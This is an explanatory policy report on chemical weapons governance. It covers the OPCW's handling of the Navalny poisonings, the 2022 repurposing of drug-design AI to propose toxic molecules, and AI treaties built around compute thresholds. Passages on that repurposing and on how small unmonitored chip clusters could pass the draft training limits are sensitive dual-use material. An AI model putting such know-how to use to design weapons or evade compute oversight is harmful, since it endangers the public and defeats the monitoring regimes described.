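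On 5 October 2021 Britain, acting for the 45 states, sent Russia four questions under Article IX, paragraph 2, which covers direct requests from one state to another and allows ten days for a reply. The states asked what Russia had done about the poisoning, what it planned to do, and why it had not agreed with the OPCW on a visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*.

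Russia replied within two days, enclosing 231 pages. In its covering note, *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), it put its own questions to Germany, France and Sweden under the same paragraph. It complained that Germany's earlier answer was unsatisfactory and that France and Sweden had never answered. It also demanded any video of OPCW staff collecting the samples in Berlin and dividing them in The Hague. It said Russian police needed the video for a "pre-investigation review" to decide whether to open a criminal case.

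Recordings from Berlin could not show what had happened in Tomsk, although an accused state has good reason to check how others handled the evidence against it. Russia had treated Navalny for two days and had its own samples. Britain called it "not credible" that Russia could not investigate the poisoning of its own citizen on its own soil.

Russia also argued that the poisoning was a provocation planned abroad. In a paper circulated by the OPCW, it cited a draft report, which it read as showing that the OPCW deployed a team at Germany's request on 20 August, when Navalny was only starting to feel ill. A badly worded sentence in the draft is a much more likely explanation than a plot. The Secretariat's 2020 summary dates the suspected poisoning to 20 August and the team's deployment to 5 September. Germany's original request, which the OPCW declassified and published in August 2021, is dated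 4 September.

France, Germany, Sweden and Britain answered Russia's questions on 18 October. The Russian Foreign Ministry acknowledged that they had met the deadline but dismissed their replies as "empty". Britain had much the same complaint about Russia's reply. Paragraph 2 requires "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern", a phrase Russia quoted to Britain in a later note. But it does not designate anyone to decide whether an answer is sufficient, so a government can meet the deadline by sending old correspondence.

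### Why the states stopped there

In November 2021, 55 states repeated the request, again without success. Kelle writes that they could next have tried a formal request through the Executive Council, a challenge inspection, or an investigation of alleged use. He doubts that any of these would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who was responsible, and he is certain that they would have divided the membership further. In 2022 he wrote that the states seemed to have decided against escalating "for the time being".

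A challenge inspection would also have faced practical obstacles. It needs a location, and by then more than a year had passed since someone used what was probably a very small amount of poison. Even at the right laboratory, inspectors might have had trouble, because a host may restrict their chemical analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, and the agent was not on the lists.

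The states' restraint is understandable, but it meant that Russia paid little within the OPCW for leaving the questions unanswered.

### The frog toxin

On 14 February 2026, almost two years after Navalny's death, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from him contained epibatidine. Russia had claimed that he died of natural causes. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes epibatidine as a toxin found in South American frogs and not naturally present in Russia. The statement's three claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

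| Claim | Stated confidence | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| The samples contained epibatidine | "Conclusively confirmed" | Analyses by national laboratories |
| Poisoning caused Navalny's death | "Highly likely" | The poison's toxicity and his reported symptoms |
| Russia was responsible | No probability given | He died in a Russian prison, so Russia had the "means, motive and opportunity" |

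Britain has kept to the cautious wording. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told the Executive Council that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine to poison Navalny, but stated without qualification that Russia had used a Novichok against him in 2020. Britain repeated "highly likely" at the Conference in November.

Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), citing the investigative outlet The Insider, reports that the samples were smuggled out of Russia. Agreement among several laboratories makes an analytical mistake unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about what happened to the samples before they arrived. Unlike in 2020, the OPCW did not collect or guard them. It is not publicly known to have tested any samples from Navalny's death, so the finding still rests on the word of the five governments.

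The case against Russia is still strong if the laboratory result is right. A rare toxin does not get into a prisoner by accident, and the prison authorities controlled what Navalny ate and who came near him.

Germany (2026) went further in March, telling the Council that the death revealed "a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme" alongside the Novichoks. One poisoning is weak evidence for a programme, since a killer would need only a tiny amount of toxin. According to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, it is unclear whether the five governments have evidence beyond the laboratory results, such as intelligence about secret production.

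### Russia's reply and the second request

Russia's OPCW representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that his country had "categorically rejected the absurd insinuations" and was ready for an expert discussion "based on facts" (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026). Other Russian officials called the accusation "necro-propaganda". According to Germany, Russia's representative also declared that Western secret services must have poisoned Navalny, a claim that would be hard to reconcile with a death from natural causes.

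On 5 March 2026 the five governments requested clarification from Russia through the Executive Council under paragraph 4 of Article IX, a step the 45 states had avoided earlier. The chairperson forwarded the request to Russia the same day. The Council discussed it the following week and "decided to remain seized of the matter", according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), which means only that it kept the issue open. It had done the same after Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked Sudan for clarification in 2025.

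Russia sent a response dated 13 March, which the OPCW circulated to Council members. France followed up on 4 May with a note about both the request and the response (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)*, 2026).

Under paragraph 4, but not paragraph 2, the Council may respond to an inadequate answer by asking the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine all the available information and report on the facts. Such a group could review the five governments' laboratory data and how they obtained the samples. That would test their claims as well as Russia's, and take Tarabrin at his word about an expert discussion.

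### Two toxins on the lists

The Schedules name only two toxins, saxitoxin and ricin, both on Schedule 1. Epibatidine is not scheduled, and a few kilograms is far below the declaration thresholds for unscheduled chemicals, so a laboratory may make that much for research without declaring it to the OPCW.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed that killing someone with a toxin effectively violates that treaty too. But the treaty has no inspectors, so a state that suspects such a killing has more to gain from going to the OPCW.

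States could add epibatidine to Schedule 1. Listing it would tighten the rules on making and trading it, although the exemption for laboratories making under 100 g a year would still apply. It might also lead the OPCW to collect reference data that help chemists recognise the toxin. But pharmacologists have studied epibatidine for its painkilling effect, so states would first have to consider how strict controls would affect research. There are also many other natural poisons, so a government that chose epibatidine because few people would think to look for it could choose another.

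### A network to find them

The general purpose criterion can be applied to a poisoning only after someone notices that there was a poison. Laboratories had an advantage in 2020 because nerve agents affect the same enzyme and this one resembled chemicals they already knew. Toxins act on the body in many different ways, so a murder can pass for a natural death if nobody looks for the right toxin, even if it is listed on a Schedule.

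The OPCW already relies on designated laboratories, under conditions that the Conference first set in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The laboratories take regular proficiency tests, including separate tests for biomedical samples such as blood. In 2026 the Secretariat drafted a decision to establish a further network for biotoxins, which are poisons from living things. Britain supported the draft in October so that the OPCW could "rapidly support their identification and attribution" wherever anyone used biotoxins.

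The latest confirmed step is the Executive Council's unanimous backing of the decision, according to Britain's statement to the November Conference, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. The Secretariat has also begun to train people. In October it invited scientists from African member states to apply for a 2027 research fellowship in biotoxin analysis, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The network will also need funding, and the OPCW is short of money.

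Better laboratories would probably do more to expose the next unlisted agent than another entry in the schedules, but they would still need samples. Navalny's supporters were able to take him to Berlin in 2020, but in 2024 he died in custody, and governments took two years to announce what had killed him. Identifying a poison also does not necessarily show who used it, so Britain's hope that the network will help with "attribution" may be optimistic.

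### Should states reaffirm the criterion?

Kelle concluded from the 2020 case that no list, "no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He still considered the Schedules useful for verification, but he wanted states parties to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states.

Kelle was concerned about assassination. He argued that the negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of armies, and that the wider ban could weaken if governments keep finding poison useful against individual opponents. States had broadened their view of the treaty before. Its text does not mention terrorists, yet the Executive Council created a working group on terrorism in December 2001. For the general purpose criterion, Kelle suggested a passage in the political declaration of the Fifth Review Conference, the treaty's five-yearly review, or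 a separate declaration, rather than a similar working group or an amendment.

A reaffirmation would create no new duty, because the treaty already bans any use of chemical weapons. It would also have limited effect on Russia, whose public replies about Navalny mainly dispute the facts. It might do more good within member states, by reminding national authorities that their duties also cover chemicals outside the Schedules.

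The Review Conference in May 2023 ended without an agreed final document, so the member states did not jointly reaffirm the general purpose criterion. Its supporters could instead seek a separate decision by a two-thirds vote, as they did on aerosolised drugs in 2021. But a divided vote could make the criterion look like the opinion of a majority, even though it already binds every state party.

The next opportunity is the Sixth Review Conference in 2028. Britain wants to use it for "substantial reform" of verification, to keep up with science and technology, including artificial intelligence. Britain also supports a revised budget for 2027 that would bring industry inspections back up to 241 a year, if the OPCW can pay for them. More inspections would help deter cheating by the chemical industry, but inspectors at declared plants would be very unlikely to find either of the poisons used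 on Navalny.

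## Toxic molecules designed by software

States could have added epibatidine to a Schedule, because pharmacologists knew about it long before anyone accused Russia of using it. But states cannot name a molecule that nobody has thought of yet, and software can now propose such molecules in large numbers. In 2022, researchers reported that a drug-design program had generated 40,000 supposedly toxic molecules in under six hours. By comparison, states parties had recently taken 600 days to add two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1.

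A Schedule can describe a whole family of chemicals, so the lists cover far more than a comparison of those figures suggests. One family added after Salisbury includes about 300 billion structures, over seven million times as many as the software produced. Diplomats therefore do not have to list each new molecule separately. The lists do miss new molecules that fall outside every family, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the molecules generated in 2022 did so, because the researchers did not publish them.

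### The 2022 demonstration

The program belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss arms control conference had invited the company to discuss how people might misuse such tools, a question its scientists had never considered. To prepare, they used the program to look for toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published an account with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

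The software only predicted the toxicity of the 40,000 molecules, and the team made and tested none of them. King's College London's news release *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) therefore claims too much when it describes them as "highly toxic". The results did include known chemical warfare agents, which suggests that the predictions had some basis, but the model could still be wrong about unfamiliar molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes more narrowly that the demonstration established how easily someone could redirect such software but left open how toxic any of the new molecules would be.

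The researchers called their experience "a wake-up call" for colleagues who use AI to discover drugs. They wanted scientific conferences and funding bodies to discuss misuse, developers to keep more control over how others use published models, and universities to teach ethics to computing students as well as chemists. They also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

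### Banned at once, perhaps never listed

A new molecule proposed by software becomes a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion as soon as a government's chemists make even a little of it to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed in the convention's schedules.

The ban may apply even before a chemical is made. A structure on a computer is not a chemical, so it cannot be a chemical weapon, but Article I also forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons, a term the treaty does not define. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the section on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), states that developing chemical weapons violates the Convention with or without AI. A government that searched for a new agent in order to use it would struggle to argue that it was not developing a chemical weapon.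 A drug company could lawfully run the same search and produce an identical file if its purpose was to weed out dangerous drug candidates.

Routine inspection is less adaptable. The rules for a Schedule apply automatically if the molecule belongs to a family listed there. If it falls outside every listed family, states do not have to name it in their declarations, and neither inspectors nor software that checks molecules against the Schedules would find an entry for it.

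States could try to list such molecules in advance, but they would need evidence that the molecules were dangerous. In 2012 the Scientific Advisory Board felt unable to assess the Novichoks without peer-reviewed data, although Soviet chemists had made them. A computer's prediction about a substance that has never existed is even weaker evidence. Additions to the lists are therefore likely to keep following confirmed discoveries or attacks.

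Chemicals that disable people pose a different difficulty because their purpose can be ambiguous. Blum thinks states may become more interested in new irritants and incapacitants than in deadlier agents, and could pass off the research as work on riot control or medicines, which the Convention permits. The 2021 decision on aerosols weakens that claim for drugs that act on the brain, but ten states voted against the decision.

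### The OPCW's expert group

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, announced an expert group on AI in July 2024. It had a one-year mandate for 2025 to examine how AI affects the Convention and what risks and opportunities it creates for implementing the treaty. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) reports that three members came from the Scientific Advisory Board and twelve from outside. They included academics, an Austrian army officer and employees of companies such as Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture chaired the group. It left political questions to the Director-General and the states parties.

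The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), made 16 recommendations. It found that AI could help the OPCW anticipate new chemicals of concern, including future threats that "may not be explicitly captured by existing schedules". The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical. The group wrote that thousands of chemicals resembling known agents might be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The Board had accepted in 2003 that some dangerous chemicals would always remain unlisted, and AI makes it easier to identify them.

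The group wants the Secretariat to explore using AI for such searches itself. The Secretariat could map chemicals that resemble known agents and predict their properties, so that laboratories would recognise a new agent before anyone used it. Predictions could also help inspectors choose protective equipment against the nerve agents that states added to the schedules in 2020, about which little information is public.

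This would be better than waiting for data from an attack, but a file of likely poisons would be dangerous to hold. Delegates worried in 2018 that even a new Schedule entry might help someone make an agent, and this file would contain far more information. The OPCW would have to keep it secret, so it would be hard to use as evidence for a public change to the lists.

### Prediction is not production

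A molecule that chemists cannot synthesise "will always remain virtual", as *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it. Even if they can make it, a weapons programme must also be able to produce enough of it, store it in a stable form and deliver it.

According to Blum, states with large chemical arsenals in the Cold War produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. He infers that an effective chemical weapon may be as hard to design as an effective drug. The Islamic State group had considerable resources and made sulphur mustard, but the agent was of poor quality and the group never used it with much success. Known agents are toxic enough that a group with little money and few chemists would gain little by inventing another.

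These are good reasons to doubt that software will soon give terrorists new nerve agents. They apply less to governments, which can hire chemists and need not worry about being stopped by their own police. Whoever poisoned Navalny in 2020 used an unlisted agent, although older ones were well known. Killing one person also takes very little poison. Large-scale chemical warfare would still require munitions, storage sites and trained troops, which are hard to hide however the agent was designed.

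Vijay Pande, an investor in biotechnology companies, dismissed the 2022 demonstration, arguing that toxic molecules are easy to find. Blum replies that a weapon needs extreme toxicity combined with suitable physical properties. His point also makes the demonstration somewhat less alarming, because a program that predicts only toxicity does not check for those properties. But drug designers also have to satisfy several requirements at once, and AI is helping them do it. The OPCW group notes that several drug candidates designed with AI have reached Phase II clinical trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. Molecules proposed by software can therefore become real substances, at least when well-funded laboratories work on them openly.

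There was little direct evidence about AI-assisted chemical weapons development. In January 2025, Blum knew of no real case and no public study devoted to the risk. The OPCW group drew mainly on published research and 26 presentations by its members, OPCW staff and invited experts.

### Automated laboratories

Much of the difficulty in making a dangerous chemical is practical skill, such as knowing what to do when a reaction goes wrong. The OPCW group agrees that the need for this skill has held back illicit production in the past, along with limited access to ingredients and equipment. It doubts the barrier will stay as high, because automated laboratories are taking over some of the work.

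The group describes two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the operator's machines carry out the experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, software also analyses the results and selects the next experiment. The group cites a study in which RAND, an American research organisation, identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Most automated laboratories are still used for advanced research, but commercial versions are spreading.

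Investigators looking for a secret weapons programme have traditionally watched for physical signs, such as purchases of chemicals and equipment. The group warns that remote and automated work could change these signs, and that monitoring purchases may then give "only a partial picture". More of the evidence would be in digital records of who used a system and what work they requested.

Remote laboratories may still help investigators in some ways. The operator can refuse a suspicious job, and the laboratory's records may be more complete than a chemist's notebook. The group sees possible gains in transparency, depending on how operators design and run their systems. A review it cites found the safety and security concerns manageable, provided that people remain clearly accountable and cybersecurity is strong.

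The laboratory is also on some state's territory, so Article VI requires that state to police the chemicals there, even if the customer is abroad. Its national authority has to know that the laboratory exists and understand what it can do. Many authorities are used to dealing with chemical manufacturers and may have no contact with a robotics company.

At a London conference in October 2026, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting US deputy assistant secretary, said that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry and other technologies were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. The OPCW group was more cautious, writing that automation "could" alter the signs of a weapons programme. It recommended that the Secretariat investigate by studying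 real uses of automated laboratories, consulting their developers and holding exercises.

### Toolmakers and warning signs

The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so the group's recommendations rely mostly on monitoring and persuasion. It wants the Secretariat to assess developments in AI regularly and keep an up-to-date list of companies that make software for planning chemical synthesis. The Secretariat would pay special attention to tools that are open to the public without checks on users, tell the companies about the risks and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The group also recommends partnerships with scientific journals, which influence what researchers publish.

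Persuasion will work best on companies with a reputation to protect and staff to spare. Blum worries more about start-ups, which may not be able to afford good security. Many will fail commercially, and a hostile government could buy one and use it as a front, perhaps without its employees knowing.

The group also proposes a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, and suggests drafting it in workshops with experts from states parties. Its examples include unusual patterns of queries and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The second example is close to the general purpose criterion, applied to research requests instead of stockpiles, and is just as hard to judge from outside. Toxicologists routinely ask about poisons, and Blum points out that software may be unable to distinguish an honest question from a malicious one when both users ask for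 the same thing. A warning sign can justify a closer look, but an official would still have to find out what the work was for, and would often need the company's records to do so.

### Declarations by hand

AI could help sooner with the OPCW's paperwork. About 90 states parties submit declarations, in any of six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff have to enter data from non-standard declarations by hand, which is slow and introduces errors. Much of the older material exists only on paper.

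The OPCW group recommends a system that would convert declarations into searchable text, translate them and extract the figures for an expert to check. It would keep each state's original wording and numbers, including mistakes, because software that silently corrected an error might hide a discrepancy an inspector needed to see. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is developing similar tools on computers with no outside connection. The group suggests that the OPCW start with a few declarations under close human supervision.

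With the data in order, staff could more easily find shipments that the exporting and importing states had reported differently, or a plant whose output had changed abruptly over several years. This would improve the part of the treaty that depends on lists and quantities, but it would do very little to reveal a newly designed molecule.

The system would also need a large initial investment, and the group wants the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers. The November 2026 budget shortfall makes both harder to pay for. Britain told that month's Conference that AI "could also change the nature and prevalence of the threat", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists agenda items including the 2027 budget, elections and peaceful uses of chemistry, but not AI.

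## AI rules that pair a broad test with a compute threshold

Governments that want to regulate AI face much the same problem as the OPCW does with molecules designed by software. They want rules that cover systems nobody has built yet, but officials need something they can measure. Several AI rules therefore combine a broad test of what a system can do with a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when the computation used to train the system reaches a set amount. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Regulators measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

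The EU's AI Act, which is already law, does not mention the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two draft treaties cite it, one from 2023 and a longer one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Neither draft names the Convention as the source of the idea of pairing a broad ban with a measurable trigger. A 2025 policy proposal uses the OPCW as a model.

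### The EU's presumption

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its kind. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

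A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Like the tonnages that oblige a chemical plant to file a declaration, the threshold creates duties without making the model unlawful.

When it notifies the Commission, a company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The burden of proof is on the company, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

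The Act also covers models below the threshold if they have high-impact capabilities, however little computation went into them. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. A company that reached the frontier with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be in roughly the position of a government with an unlisted poison, because the law would still apply even though the compute count alone would not identify the model.

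The two parts of the test can come to cover different models, because the meaning of "most advanced" changes with the technology while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, developers had trained about 30 models above that threshold by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. As the technology advances, the threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. It can also miss capable models, because better training methods let developers match today's best models with less computation.

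The Act therefore lets the Commission amend the threshold and add other indicators. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. National parliaments do not have to ratify the amendment. This resembles the short route for changing the Schedules, except that one state's objection sends a Schedule change to a vote, while blocking a change to the EU threshold takes a majority in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

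The Act exempts whole fields rather than listing permitted purposes the way Article II of the Convention does. They include AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes and models developed solely for scientific research. The military, which the Convention chiefly restrains, is therefore largely outside the EU's rules.

### A ban on superintelligence "by any means"

MIRI's draft is much more ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

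Article I forbids parties to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence "by any means". The words "by any means" matter because a ban limited to present methods would encourage researchers to find new ones. Parties must also avoid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This makes Article I mainly an outcome-based ban, because it depends on what a system could do, regardless of its makers' purpose. A laboratory that built such a system to cure cancer would be in breach. The words "seek to develop" add an element of intention, so a failed attempt would also be a breach.

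No inspector could safely test a system against that definition, and a positive result might come too late. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the parties therefore presume that a developer who breaks the limits on training without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence. Unlike the EU's presumption, which concerns a model's capabilities and which a company can contest, this one concerns the developer's intent, and the draft provides no procedure for rebutting it.

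### The limits and what they trigger

The draft's main limits apply to training. A separate, lower limit applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model, including any model that predates the agreement. The draft's unit for hardware is the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Limit | What happens above it | What stays permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | Prohibition | Larger runs under special exemptions, with oversight |
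| 10²³ FLOP in post-training | Prohibition | Use of existing models, and smaller changes to them |
| 10²² FLOP in a training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Smaller runs without any oversight |
| 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory | Transfer to a declared, monitored facility | Smaller groups of chips elsewhere, if owners do not combine them |

The top limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so training a new model large enough to trigger the European presumption would require an exemption. Developers had already exceeded this limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave a margin for better training methods. They would let people keep running the older models, partly because many can already be downloaded freely and governments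 could not recall them.

For a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to give the coalition's technical staff its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The staff could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities worried them.

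The developer would also have to use only training methods from an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. A method missing from this list would be barred from any monitored run until the technical staff approved it, whereas a chemical missing from the Schedules may escape routine inspection.

Under the draft, a hospital group could use 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a model to read scans without permission. At 5 × 10²² FLOP, it would have to report the run, use approved methods and wait for both inspectors. At 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need an exemption, which the draft allows for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the head of the technical staff considers safe. If it went ahead without an exemption, the parties would have to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

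These exemptions are the draft's closest equivalent to the Convention's permitted purposes, but they give officials more discretion. The hospital would have to persuade an international body, whereas a waterworks can hold chlorine without asking the OPCW for permission because Article II already permits peaceful purposes. The exemptions apply only to training, since superintelligence itself would be unlawful for any purpose while the agreement lasted.

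### Why sixteen chips

To prevent developers from evading the training limit in secret, Article V would require states to bring every larger group of AI chips into declared facilities. States would have 120 days to find and move the chips. They would also have to update a register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. If the technical staff could not verify what the chips in a facility were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

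Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, too much for almost any hobbyist. Scher and colleagues picked the number by working out how long such a group would take to reach the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second when it uses low-precision numbers. If sixteen of them run at half that speed, which is realistic but optimistic, they manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. A run of 10²² FLOP then takes

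10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds

or roughly a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about two years. A cheat with a small unmonitored group of chips could therefore pass the lowest limit easily, but would need great patience to reach the highest.

By the same calculation, sixteen chips would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Someone could therefore download one of the powerful older models and use unmonitored hardware to modify it beyond the legal limit. This would be a violation, but the other parties could learn of it only through an informer or intelligence work.

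The definition also counts memory and the connections between chips, to stop people from splitting a large group into small ones that work together. States would still struggle to find small groups. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement would tightly control chip exports to states outside it, and the coalition's council could cap the number of chips the world makes each year.

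### Restricting research

Limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which sixteen chips could do in a week. A single invention can speed this up. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

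Article VIII therefore directly restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites in ways that could evade monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The coalition's technical staff would class each kind of work as controlled, so that states must monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

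These are the draft's most intrusive provisions, and the hardest to check. Under the draft, publishing a paper could itself be an offence, whereas the Convention controls chemicals and lets chemists publish papers on toxic ones. The proposed checks include interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a handful of people using ordinary computers to work on a different approach to AI might escape notice.

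### Who could change the numbers

The coalition would have an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, and a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General. The technical body could propose changes to the limits on training and chips and redraw the boundaries of restricted research, but either country could veto any change.

In an emergency, the Director-General could change these rules alone and immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would be much faster than the first additions to Schedule 1, which took 600 days. However, the power to outlaw a training run overnight is a lot of authority for one official whom two governments appoint and can recall.

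Changes to the articles of MIRI's agreement would need only the agreement of the council's members. Other parties could suggest amendments but not vote on them, so a country that joined would be accepting in advance any changes the United States and China later agreed on. Under the Convention, any state party can block an amendment to the articles.

### What the draft takes from the Convention

Scher and colleagues follow each article with a commentary on its precedents. They model the main ban, in Article I, on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than on the Convention, and also cite a ban on blinding laser weapons as a case of forbidding a technology early. For numerical limits, they cite the 1922 naval treaty that capped the size of warships and a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The commentary mentions the Convention's lists only as a precedent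 for controls on exports and production, and does not mention the general purpose criterion.

The draft treaty borrows mostly procedure from the Convention. Its challenge inspections, much of its process for settling disputes, and the model for its unlimited duration come from there. A state would have five days to answer another's concerns, instead of the Convention's ten, because AI develops faster. The commentary also suggests that wording similar to Article XV, which distinguishes amendments from technical changes, could make the draft more flexible.

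The draft's inspection rules differ considerably from the Convention's. The Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless its council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Under the draft, the council must agree to an inspection by consensus, and nothing in Article X excludes a member from a decision about its own territory, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Access would be faster, within 24 hours of the council's decision rather than within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would also be the best able to refuse inspections. The draft relies on each of them to watch the other with its own intelligence services.

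An undated version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much closer to the Convention. It has a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, and according to its commentary, both the structure and the names come from the OPCW. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can order a challenge inspection by majority vote. This version is probably the earlier one, since its definition of a chip group does not yet include the limit on memory. If so, the drafters moved away from the OPCW's structure towards one that leaves the decisions to the two leading AI powers.

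Article XII of the AI treaty has no real counterpart in the Convention. It authorises any party, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities where there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, even in a state that never joined the treaty. The OPCW can recommend collective measures to its members and refer a grave case to the United Nations, but the Convention does not authorise one member to attack another's chemical plants.

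### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti (2023) credits the Convention more openly in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier and much shorter draft. He writes that the draft incorporates "some principles" from the Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and another proposed AI treaty, but does not specify which principles came from which source.

Miotti's draft shows the Convention's influence in its definition of artificial intelligence, which begins with the words "the following, together or separately", just as the Convention's definition of chemical weapons does. In the Convention, the phrase extends the definition to a gas shell even when it is empty. In Miotti's draft, it introduces six overlapping descriptions of AI, and "any of the following" would have worked as well.

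The draft requires states to ban human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, whether civilian or military, however little computation they use. States must also ban any system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, even if it isn't dangerous. For systems between the "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers must show that they follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and security requirements.

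The upper figure matches MIRI's, but the two limits differ. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the numbers developers now mostly use in training, while Scher and colleagues count in 16-bit terms. More importantly, Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development. Companies would have to withdraw all existing models above the threshold, which MIRI's draft would let them keep running.

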